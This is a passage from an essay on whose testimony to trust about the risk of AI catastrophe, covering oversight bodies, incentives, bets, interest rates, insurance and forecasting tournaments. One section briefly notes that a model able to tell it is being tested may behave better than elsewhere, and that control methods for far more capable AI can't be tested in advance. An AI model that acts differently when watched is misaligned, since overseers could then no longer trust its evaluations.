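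An outsider doesn't need to believe that a cheap test will work before trying it. Suppose the light bulbs cost $1,000 and a winter without depression is worth $20,000 to the couple. A 10% chance of success is worth $2,000, so they should try. But a failure must do little harm, the result must be quick and easy to read, and the people who bear the risk must have agreed to it. They must also not give up something better in the meantime. Trying more light after the light box has failed meets that last condition, but treating a child's cancer with herbs doesn't, because it delays better treatment. Even a test that looks harmless needs some care. One reader who commented on the trial found that a home-made lamp tanned the skin, and decided to filter out the ultraviolet light. This argument for testing doesn't extend to the Bank of Japan, because an outsider can't try out a new monetary policy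 at home.

To believe with confidence that the experts are wrong, the outsider needs evidence that he is more accurate than they are on this question. An argument that anyone can check is enough, like the sum that refuted Euler. So is a long record of scored disagreements on similar questions, if it includes the ones he lost.

If he has neither, he can show his argument to the experts. Lewis says the outsider's confidence should match his best forecast of what the experts would think after seeing it. Lewis also passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion for testing that forecast. The outsider and a sceptic agree to hire an expert to read the argument. If the expert moves significantly towards the outsider's view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the outsider pays.

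An outsider who loses that bet may blame the same bad incentives that made him doubt the experts. Sometimes he will have a point, because an expert may not change her mind in public if doing so would hurt her. He can allow for that before the bet by choosing someone with nothing to lose, such as a retired specialist, and asking for her answer in private. If she still isn't persuaded, he should become less confident.

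## AI catastrophe: who is responsible for the question and who is paid to answer it

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. To judge how likely it is, people need some idea of when AI might become powerful enough to cause it, and in 2021 hardly anyone had the job of working that out. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines* that no field of experts existed for the question. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded much of the research he relied on.

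Karnofsky wanted to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economic history and philosophy, and no job or qualification covers them all. He didn't want to leave it to AI researchers, because building a technology is different from forecasting it. He compared relying on them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also wondered whether the work suited a university, since it is more like predicting who will win an election than studying how governments behave.

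Karnofsky estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, which was close to what AI researchers said in surveys, so he wasn't contradicting any experts. Some readers would still prefer to wait until hundreds or thousands of specialists had debated the question and reached a consensus, as they have on climate change. Karnofsky had some sympathy with this, and agreed that the existing discussion was small and insular, but he gave three reasons not to wait. Transformative AI might arrive before the consensus did. Publishing the claim was also the best way to attract a good rebuttal, if there was one. And people who wait for a consensus on every idea can never be among the first to act on an important one.

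These are good reasons to investigate and prepare. Doing so requires much less confidence than believing does. They don't make his dates more accurate. He had paid outside experts to review the technical reports behind his estimate, and none found a fatal flaw, but he conceded that the people with the best objections might think the subject too silly to bother with.

### Who has the job in late 2026

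Many more people now work on the question of AI catastrophe, and some have an official duty to do so. To be responsible for the question, they would need a mandate, the right qualifications and some penalty for answering badly.

The safety teams at AI companies are probably the best qualified to answer the question, since they can examine a model before anyone else sees it. In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House. Each has since agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are also supposed to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

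An AI company's safety team can be responsible for judging whether the company's next model is safe. That is a narrower question than whether several competing companies will together cause a catastrophe. The team also answers to an employer that wants to release the model. An auditor is in much the same position as the toxicologist who hopes for another contract.

Governments have a broader mandate but less access. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration's task force has told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's earlier article, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day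 clock*.

The United States and Britain also have government institutes that test advanced models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make companies submit their models for assessment. It points out that CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release before the requirement had real force. It adds that legal liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, but the proposal hardly explains how liability would work.

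Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would change this, though none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

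Any of these would make it clearer who is responsible for the question. But a court can't fine anyone after human extinction, so liability can only punish smaller disasters and near misses. It would deter catastrophe to the extent that the same carelessness causes both small accidents and large ones.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official summary of expert opinion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments support it. The writers are well qualified and have a mandate to review the evidence, but they don't have to commit to a probability of catastrophe and would face no obvious penalty if their summary turned out to be misleading.

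Academic and nonprofit researchers who study the question have mostly chosen it themselves. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that the question has reached mainstream economics. Jones calculates that an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's output per person. If AI posed that risk over twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. The calculation is useful to a government that already has a probability in mind, but Jones's job doesn't require him to estimate one.

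The field that was missing in 2021 now exists, but it is fragmented. Someone may have to say whether a particular model can help build a weapon, but no one will lose a job for putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% when it is 40%, or the reverse.

### What each side gains from its answer

Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, and some have become rich as a result. Critics say this gives staff a reason to believe that it is safe to keep building AI. The staff can reply that they understand the systems better than outsiders do and would die in a catastrophe like everyone else.

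Wanting to stay alive is a weaker safeguard against AI catastrophe than it seems. Suppose an employee values her life at $10 million, the figure implied by Jones's calculation, and a public warning from her would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. The added safety is worth $10 to her, and she could lose her job for speaking out. She may still give the warning, but out of concern for other people rather than self-interest.

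Safety researchers face the opposite charge. Their funders take the risk seriously, and a researcher who concluded that it was negligible would be arguing that his own field should close. He can answer that he could earn far more at an AI company, and that many of his colleagues were worried before there was any money in it. That is a fair defence of their sincerity, but it doesn't address selection. People who think the risk is tiny seldom apply to work on it, so a survey of safety researchers would find a lot of concern even if none of them had ever adjusted an opinion to please a funder.

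Academics outside safety research need to publish, and people worried about AI say that speculation about extinction is hard to publish. They also say that computer scientists would rather not frighten the public about their own subject. Academics can reply that a topic with little data should be hard to publish on. Both sides may be right, in which case academic silence is weak evidence that the risk is small.

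Some well-known sceptics have spent years calling the fear of AI science fiction, and would look foolish if they changed their minds. Each year without a catastrophe also makes them look right, while a pessimist who correctly predicted extinction would get no credit, because no one would survive to give it. Sceptics reply that predictions of doom have been wrong many times, and that the people who make them can always move the date. They add that frightening predictions also bring book sales and invitations.

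Insurers are the only group here whose income depends directly on estimating AI losses correctly. They lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers to competitors if they charge too much. But they gain nothing from estimating losses they will never have to pay for.

A reader who accepts all of these charges should discount every side's testimony and rely on his prior and whatever he can learn from the arguments themselves. Bias on both sides is no reason to conclude that the truth lies halfway between them.

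### Warnings from people who build AI

The earlier result on testimony against interest suggests one exception. When a toxicologist who would profit by saying "safe" says "dangerous", her verdict keeps its full likelihood ratio no matter how corrupt her field is. Leaders of AI companies seem to be in the same position when they warn that their own technology could end in disaster. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people "in control of the future".

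AI company leaders' warnings of catastrophe may also be advertising. A product that might take over the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones. Suppose 20% of leaders say what their evidence suggests, and their evidence is right 70% of the time. Another 30% always warn of danger because it attracts investors, and the remaining 50% always reassure. A warning is then (0.14 + 0.3)/(0.06 + 0.3), or about 1.2, times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, compared with 2.3 times if nobody gained by warning.

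The advertising theory doesn't fit every case. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, months before OpenAI existed and long before it had anything to sell. The theory also explains some warnings better than others. Calling a model astonishingly powerful is good publicity, but saying the government should be able to block its release could cost the company billions. The company would lose less if the same limit applied to every competitor, so a warning is most informative when the company giving it slows down alone.

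Researchers who resign have usually given up more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to promote the company. He has since become well known for his forecasts, but he could hardly have counted on that.

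His sacrifice is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. A company with thousands of employees will contain some who are sincerely but mistakenly alarmed, and they are the most likely to leave and give interviews. The colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed are harder to interpret, because the company pays them to stay. A resignation is probably better evidence of how the company treats safety, which a former employee has seen firsthand, than of the chance of extinction, which he has to estimate like everyone else.

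### Why an ordinary bet on extinction fails

Hanson's remedy for biased testimony was to make people bet. Suppose a bank sells a pair of his coupons for $10. One pays $10 in 2040 if AI has killed everyone, and the other pays $10 if it hasn't. The first coupon is worthless to a buyer whether they think extinction is 1% or 90% likely, because they could not spend the money if it paid out.

The second coupon doesn't help, because it should sell for the same price as a government bond that returns $10 in 2040, whatever people believe about AI. If we ignore other ways for humanity to end, the two pay in exactly the same futures, since nobody will be left to cash the bond either if everyone is dead. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives the general rule that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about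 futures in which money still has value.

People can make ordinary bets on other effects of AI. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The side that expects this put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance is 20%. Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a similar bet over twenty years. Such bets give people a reason to think hard about how fast AI will change the economy, but someone who expects a boom doesn't necessarily expect a catastrophe after it.

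To learn anything about extinction from a price, we have to compare money now with money later.

### When the sceptic pays first

The simplest way to bet on AI catastrophe is for the sceptic to pay in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

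Caplan saw his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate he could have doubled his money by 2030 without the bet. Sumner, the economist who had influenced Yudkowsky's view of Japan, asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

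Sumner's question shows why the bet reveals little about how likely people think extinction is. Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 2%. He would owe about $129 in 2030, compared with $200 to Caplan, and extinction would cancel both debts. The bank loan would therefore be the better deal however likely he thought extinction was. If he had savings, he could instead spend $100 that would otherwise have grown to the same $129. Only a pessimist with no savings and no cheaper credit has a financial reason to accept Caplan's terms. Such a person, discounting the future at 2% a year, should accept only if they think extinction is at least 35% likely, so a refusal doesn't distinguish an estimate of 0% from one of 30%.

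Yudkowsky's acceptance isn't much more informative. He said he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars while Caplan kept winning, and he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the date.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500 in 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, an annual return of at least 19%, and the break-even probability for a pessimist without other credit rises to about 46%. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who was borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and thinks doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously. That argument might embarrass someone nearly certain of extinction within a few years, but someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely has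 to plan for the 80% chance that he will still owe the money.

### What interest rates can show

Everyone who saves or borrows is trading money now for money later, so interest rates combine the views of many more people than a private bet does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates would rise if investors expected either a catastrophe or an enormous boom. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be rich. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest. In symbols,

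r ≈ ρ + h + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer the present for its own sake, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The table uses ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the values Chow and colleagues take as their benchmark, and spreads each extinction risk evenly over the years.

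| What investors expect | h | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 20 years | 0.5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 50% chance of extinction within 20 years | 3.5% | 2% | 6.5% |
| 90% chance of extinction within 10 years | 23% | 2% | 26% |
| Explosive growth, no extinction | 0 | 30% | 31% |

In an earlier blog post on the same argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and concluded that the market was "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. In May 2026 the market's real rate for the five years beginning in 2031 was still only about 2%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. Investors didn't think that either of the bottom two rows was close to certain.

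They may still have thought extinction 10% likely. That would add only half a percentage point to the rate, and the formula isn't nearly accurate enough to detect it. Even with no extinction risk, it gives a rate of 3%, almost double the actual rate in 2022. Britain sold a 50-year bond in 2021 with a real rate of −2.4%, which shows how strongly other things can affect rates.

If rates do rise, we can't tell from the formula whether investors expect a boom, a disaster or some other change. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets might finally be reacting to AI, but because of the huge sums companies were spending on it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also been debating AI's effect on rates.

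Interest rates might even fall, because people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model allows for differences between households. In that model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to almost zero.

Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields, the returns investors get on bonds, moved around the time of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The simple argument seems to predict the opposite.

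In the basic model, the average release lowered either investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. The second reading is hard to believe if the effects lasted. Thirty such falls would add up to almost three percentage points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate at least that high.

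Other economists explain the falls in yields differently. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* describes work by Howard Kung and James Paron, who suggest that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. In Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. They do think investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to it.

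Low interest rates are also weaker evidence against extinction than against a boom. Chow and colleagues estimate that investors could easily make $1 trillion from American government bonds alone if the market is wrong. An investor who correctly foresees a boom can bet on higher rates and collect when the boom comes, but one who correctly foresees extinction profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

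There is little direct evidence that people save less when they fear for humanity. Chow and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, but a new treatment is much easier to believe in than a disputed argument about AI. They also cite a few studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less.

### Cowen's challenge

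The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to bet against the stock market. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen argues that someone worried about AI catastrophe can keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if the market falls a long way. A put option is the right to sell at a price fixed in advance, so it becomes valuable in a crash. Cowen thinks many bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the holder could collect well before everyone dies. He suspects that worried people don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

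Whether the puts are a good buy depends mostly on how likely that period of alarm is. Suppose they cost $5,000 a year and pay $200,000 in a crash. Because sellers want a profit, ordinary crashes make the puts worth only $4,000. Now suppose an investor thinks there is a 2% chance of AI catastrophe each year. If half of all catastrophes would begin with a crash that left time to collect, the puts are worth another $2,000 to her and she should buy them. If only one in ten would, they are worth another $400 and she shouldn't. So Cowen and Chivers could agree about the chance of extinction and still disagree about whether to buy the puts.

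The journalist Matthew Yglesias offers a different reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He says people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some of them recommend options that pay if the market rises very fast. They think AI will be extremely powerful and might therefore kill everyone, and for an investor the power matters more than the danger. He finds it a little embarrassing that their portfolios look so much like those of AI enthusiasts. A portfolio is little evidence of whether someone thinks AI is dangerous, though it can show whether they think it is a bubble.

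Cowen's inference about what people believe deep down is also weak, because hardly anyone buys puts against anything. If 5% of sincere worriers and 1% of insincere ones would buy them, not buying has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, for sincerity, which makes it only slight evidence of insincerity.

### Insurance against smaller disasters

Insurers could price the risk of AI accidents that most people would survive. Some already sell cover for losses caused by AI errors, and others have started to exclude such losses from ordinary business policies.

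An insurer may exclude AI losses without expecting a catastrophe. Suppose a thousand companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever get more than twenty. But if the companies all use the same model and can only fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer with $1 billion would survive the first and go bankrupt in the second.

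The price of insurance also doesn't reflect damage beyond what the insurer can pay. An insurer with $1 billion to lose and a 1% annual chance of the shared failure has an expected loss of $10 million a year, whether the failure would do $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Premiums can therefore show how often insurers expect AI accidents to happen, and insurers will use claims to correct those estimates, but premiums can't show how bad the worst accident would be. A liability law like the SAFE AI Act would make developers want much more of this insurance, which would make prices more accurate for survivable accidents.

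### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward forecasters for accurately predicting the forecasts of other skilled people. Those forecasts are available within days, so researchers can check the predictions even if the question is about the year 2100.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate answers. Teams that can't talk to each other have to guess each other's answers. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best guess at their answer is its own best estimate of the truth. In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that events later settled. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored against the actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

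*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's answer when the question is about human extinction, where accuracy feedback comes slowly if at all. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard and set aside what they would like to be true, as long as they expect the other group to do the same. But they receive the same reward whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Suppose a forecaster's own evidence puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, but she expects the other group to say 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the group's answer, she expects a penalty of 0.0064 for saying 10% and none for saying 2%, so she says 2%.

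She is in a similar position to the experts who want to look accurate and end up repeating what everyone already believes. On questions resolved within months, skilled groups have learned from past mistakes where the truth usually lies, so each has good reason to expect the other to be accurate. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting human extinction, so the first study's success may not carry over to it.

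## AI catastrophe: which predictions can be checked

Someone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity is predicting that AI will become powerful enough to do it, that it will behave in ways its makers don't want, and that their safeguards will fail. People will learn within months whether some of these predictions are right, but they will learn about others only when it is too late to prevent the catastrophe.

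Predictions about how fast AI's abilities will grow are the easiest to check, because companies release new models every few months and outside groups test them on the same tasks as the old ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* how one such result changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The whole group now expects this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They should know within about a year whether they overreacted.

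Feedback on how models behave is patchier. Researchers test models in staged situations and millions of people use them every day, so people soon notice open misbehaviour. But a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, and a weak model's good behaviour may not show how a stronger one would behave.

Safeguards also differ in how well they can be tested. A filter meant to stop people from using a model to write computer viruses is tested whenever someone tries to get around it. But a method for controlling an AI far more capable than its makers can't be fully tested until such an AI exists, and by then a failure might be permanent.

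Nobody will get useful feedback on predictions of catastrophe itself. Even the years in which it doesn't happen provide very little evidence. Suppose a pessimist thinks extinction is 50% likely by 2100 and spreads that risk evenly over the 74 years, while an optimist thinks it is impossible. The pessimist puts the chance of surviving any given year at about 99%, so surviving one year favours the optimist by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, and surviving ten years by 1.1.

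| Part of the question | Ownership | Incentive for accuracy | Feedback | Do the three hold together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast capabilities grow | No single owner, but anyone can measure and compete | Fairly strong for investors and forecasters | Within months | Nearly |
| How models behave | Companies, for their own models | Mixed, since companies also want to sell | Good for open misbehaviour, poor for anything a model hides | Partly |
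| Whether safeguards work | Companies, for their own models | Mixed, for the same reason | Good for today's models, none for far more capable ones | Partly, and only for today's models |
| Whether the result is catastrophe | Nobody | Very weak | None in time to use | No |

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to quantify the last row ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who predict the near future well hold any particular view about the distant future.

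The participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and wrote out their reasons. The organisers scored short-range forecasts against what happened. They used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, and also paid bonuses for persuasive reasons.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% |
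| He says so by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Year in which an advanced AI system first passes a set of demanding tests | 2060 | 2046 |

The AI experts disagreed widely about the probability of extinction. A quarter of them put it at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%. The superforecasters were agreeing more with one another, but not with the experts. Only nine AI experts answered that question, though, so one or two of them could have caused most of the increase in the experts' spread.

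The exact figures deserve little weight for other reasons too. Commenters on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more open to strange ideas.

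The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested this.

The participants weren't always consistent, either. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

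### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
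| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. If we treat each group as one forecaster and multiply the four ratios, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four outcomes weren't independent, because they all depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong. Counting them as one large surprise is safer, and gives a ratio of perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

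The experts' advantage also looks less impressive beside the results for green technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. Perhaps specialists usually expect fast progress in their own technology, and AI happened to progress quickly.

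The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical individual in either group was less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

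### Eighteen months of underestimates

Later forecasts erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

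Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard problems with checkable answers. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but by September 2026 the score was 94%. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one with a $1 million Millennium Prize, but AI did so in 2026. Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

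Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, but the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. Many of the misses in Todd's list share a cause, as with the tournament's AI questions. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often set his own predictions halfway between the old trend and the new one.

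He had noticed that mistake by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Good feedback should lead to this kind of correction, which took him less than a year.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026), the blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky's book, calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because human forecasters underestimate it. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics and economics, but they underestimate AI progress too. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is an anomaly.

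The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question concerned the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

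The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both thought it 80% likely before 2100. If it did come, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, the experts' overall chance of AGI by then is 40%, half of 80%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

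### Whether to defer to superforecasters

On the strong reading of the argument, people should defer only where experts are rewarded for being right. Superforecasters meet this condition better than anyone else in the debate, because Tetlock's project selected them purely for their forecasting scores. This reading therefore implies that their 0.38% is the best available estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. But they also gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

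The forecasters' record on AI seems to discredit their estimate of the risk. An AI that never becomes powerful can't kill everyone, so a person who expects slow progress will tend to see little danger. Their habits of thought may matter even more. Forecasters usually score well by assuming that things will go on much as before, as the tournament's simple no-change rule did. That habit would lead them to underestimate both sudden progress in AI and any disaster without a precedent. If they arrived at 0.38% that way, the figure deserves little trust.

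The opposite view is that mistakes about speed say little about danger. The tournament's own figures give this some support. If only AGI could cause extinction, then

P(extinction by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, if AGI comes by then)

The superforecasters' medians imply that the last term is 0.38/75, or about 0.5%, and the AI experts' medians imply 3/87, or about 3.4%. So the groups hardly disagreed about whether AGI would come this century, but their estimates of what it would do differed almost sevenfold. These figures are rough, because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other and only five AI experts answered the question about AGI.

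The date of AGI still matters, because an early arrival leaves people less time to prepare and more years in which things can go wrong. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction more than quadrupled, to about 1%. By their own reasoning, being wrong about speed should therefore raise their estimate to about 1%, but not to 10% or 50%.

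Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and they now expect some milestones sooner. Yet 70% of them think AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. They seem to have come to expect faster progress without becoming gloomier than the experts. The question about overall effect wasn't about extinction, though, and someone could expect a good outcome while thinking there is a 10% chance of a terrible one.

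The tournament also showed practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-range risk. This doesn't favour either side very much, since those questions included the price of hydrogen as well as the progress of AI. But it means nobody can yet say whether the most accurate participants were the worried ones or the calm ones. The next large group of questions won't resolve until 2030.

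Correctly predicting rapid AI progress doesn't make someone an authority on its dangers. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI assistants in 2026. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, expecting much more AI propaganda than there was and an internet that split along ideological lines. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out. If so, some of the relevant skill may belong to superforecasters, who earned their reputation on political questions, though only on ones that resolved quickly.

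The superforecasters' errors about speed are a good reason to disregard their 2022 dates and raise their 2022 estimate of the risk somewhat, but not to adopt the estimate of whoever predicted the fastest progress.

### Whether the probabilities have any basis

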